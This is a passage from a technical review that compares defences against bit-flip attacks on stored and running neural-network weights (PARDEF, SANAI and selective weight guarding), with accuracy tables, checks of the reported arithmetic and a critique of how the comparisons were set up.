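| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 72.36 | 67.09 | 37.40 | 20.63 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-32 | 53.93 | 51.45 | 26.52 | 13.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-16 | 61.27 | 57.41 | 29.17 | 14.82 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-Tiny | 72.20 | 70.83 | About 40.0 | Not reported |
| ImageNet | DeiT-Small | 79.90 | 77.84 | About 46.9 | Not reported |

PARDEF lowers clean accuracy by between 1.37 and 5.27 percentage points, far more than most of the cleaning methods. It protects the models, since the unprotected DeiT models fell to about 2% and 6% accuracy under the same attack. But a defended ResNet-32 still gets half of the CIFAR-10 images wrong after 75 bit flips in the stored file, and almost three quarters wrong if the flips occur after the model is loaded. Duan and colleagues designed PARDEF to protect against tampering with stored files and treat corruption of running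 memory as outside its scope.

The DeiT accuracies under attack are estimates from attack success rates, the measure that Duan and colleagues mainly use. It is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, so

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate) + repaired answers / all answers

The estimates leave out the last term. Duan and colleagues seem to have left it out too, because their six accuracies for flips in the file match the first term to within 0.01 percentage points. Accuracy during an attack can also be poor even when the attack's success rate is low. A defence with 60% clean accuracy and a 30% attack success rate leaves 42% of answers right, while one with 90% clean accuracy and a 45% attack success rate leaves about 50% right.

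A defence may also refuse to load a damaged file. PARDEF's loader is supposed to stop if it finds damage it can't repair. In a test with 50 flips, it repaired 64% to 70% of the damaged blocks, detected but could not repair 29% to 36%, and decoded at most 0.6% wrongly. If an attack damaged ten blocks and each had a 68% chance of repair, the file would load only about 2% of the time. The paper doesn't explain how refused files count towards its accuracy figures. A comparison should count refusals separately, because a model that doesn't load can't give any right answers.

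Comparing the file's hash with that of a trusted copy would also detect tampering before loading, without changing any weights. In exchange for lower clean accuracy, PARDEF therefore mainly adds the ability to keep using a damaged file and some protection while the model runs.

Duan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how all three parts work but did not have the key. On ResNet-32 with CIFAR-10, the success rates correspond to these accuracies:

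| Corruption | Unprotected | PARDEF |
|---|---|---|
| 50 chosen flips | 16% | 47% |
| Changes to a few chosen channels | 6% | 36% |
| Small changes to many weights | 74% | 82% |

The unprotected model has no key or code to work around, so the attacks on it were slightly different. Duan and colleagues did not repeat the combined attack on the ImageNet models.

On the same network, the coded 8-bit weights alone reduced clean accuracy by 0.68 pp, the run-time noise alone by 0.38 pp and the reordering alone by 0.03 pp. All three together reduced it by 1.64 pp, more than the 1.09 pp sum of the separate losses. The experiments did not include an 8-bit model without the code, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from the number format.

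The missing 8-bit baseline also affects the overhead figures. PARDEF's files are about 70% smaller than the 32-bit originals, but about 18% larger than plain 8-bit files would be. The median time per image rose by up to 7%, and an attacker who forces every image to take 25 passes can make the model take almost four times as long. Running the passes together on the graphics card avoids much of the delay when the card has spare capacity, so a busy server might slow down more.

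PARDEF had the smallest clean loss in its own comparison, but the competing defences did much worse there than in earlier reports. Yan and colleagues list the earlier figures:

| Defence | Clean loss in earlier reports | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 (Duan and colleagues) | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 (Duan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIN | 4.1 | 10.17 pp | 7.44 pp |
| RA-BNN | 2.9 | 7.67 pp | 3.30 pp |
| Aegis | 1.2 | 17.20 pp | 6.67 pp |

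All three require retraining, and the result depends on the training recipe. Duan and colleagues acknowledge the gap for Aegis and present their figure as a reproduction under common conditions. Going by the earlier figure, Aegis would lose less clean accuracy than PARDEF does on either network.

### An error-correcting code inside the weights

The SANAI method of Rahaman and colleagues also uses a code, but it corrects weights as the hardware reads them from memory, so it can handle errors that occur after loading. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR images matched that of the unprotected 8-bit models. With random errors in up to 12% of the exposed bits, ten vision networks and ten language models stayed within about 1 pp of their clean accuracy.

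Deliberately chosen bit flips also had little effect on protected models. On CIFAR-10, 500 of these flips reduced an unprotected ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.1%, about the level of guessing, while the protected model scored 94.9%. On ImageNet, a protected ResNet-50 tolerated four times the error rate it could with the best earlier scheme.

A secret key spreads neighbouring weights over different groups of the code, so an attacker can't easily overload one group. An attacker who knew about the code needed 23 times as many errors to do the same damage as on an undefended model. In another test, an attack adapted to the defence flipped 1.17 million bits in a language model with 8 billion weights, and the decoder restored the model's exact clean scores.

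These results assume that errors hit only the protected layers and never the layers that hold the check bits. The assumption matters a great deal at high error rates. In the stronger of the two codes, each group has 48 data bits and 88 check bits, and the decoder can correct 12 errors:

errors per group if only data bits flip = 0.12 × 48 = 5.8

errors per group if check bits flip too = 0.12 × 136 = 16.3

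If errors occurred throughout memory, most groups would exceed the limit, so the result for 12% errors would probably not hold. The code can still work at lower error rates, but a tester should expose the whole model to errors to find the rate at which it fails.

In the design study, a checking circuit for SANAI would add 0.41% to the accelerator chip's area. According to the paper, this circuit detects single flips, so full correction may need more area.

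### ImageNet and CIFAR results

Most of the detailed results for these defences come from tests on small images. CIFAR images are 32 × 32 pixels. Tiny-ImageNet is a separate test from ImageNet, with 64 × 64 pixel images in 200 classes.

| Work | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on smaller images |
|---|---|---|
| *BARE-AI* | ViT-B with 50 and 100 flips | – |
| Galil and colleagues | Protection of selected weights in ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNet-V2 and ViT-B/16 | – |
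| Duan and colleagues | DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Small | ResNet-32 and VGG-16, including attackers who know the defence |
| Rahaman and colleagues | ResNet-50 with random errors | ResNet-18 with 500 chosen flips |

Galil and colleagues' defence is the simplest because it guards the most sensitive weights without changing any. Guarding 1% of ResNet-50's weights cut the mean relative accuracy loss over one to ten flips from 93.87% to 1.30%. They state that this level of protection nullifies the attack on every model tested, but in their results MobileNet-V2 still had a mean loss of 44.30%.

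These figures can't be used to rank the defences. PARDEF's 50.16% and SANAI's 94.9% both come from small ResNets on CIFAR-10, but the tests used different networks, attacks and number formats, and allowed errors in different places. A fair comparison would start from one checkpoint, such as the newer ResNet-50 weights, and compare every defended model with both the 32-bit original and a plain 8-bit copy. It would also allow the same number of bit flips anywhere in memory, including check bits and keys, and let the attacker adapt to each defence.
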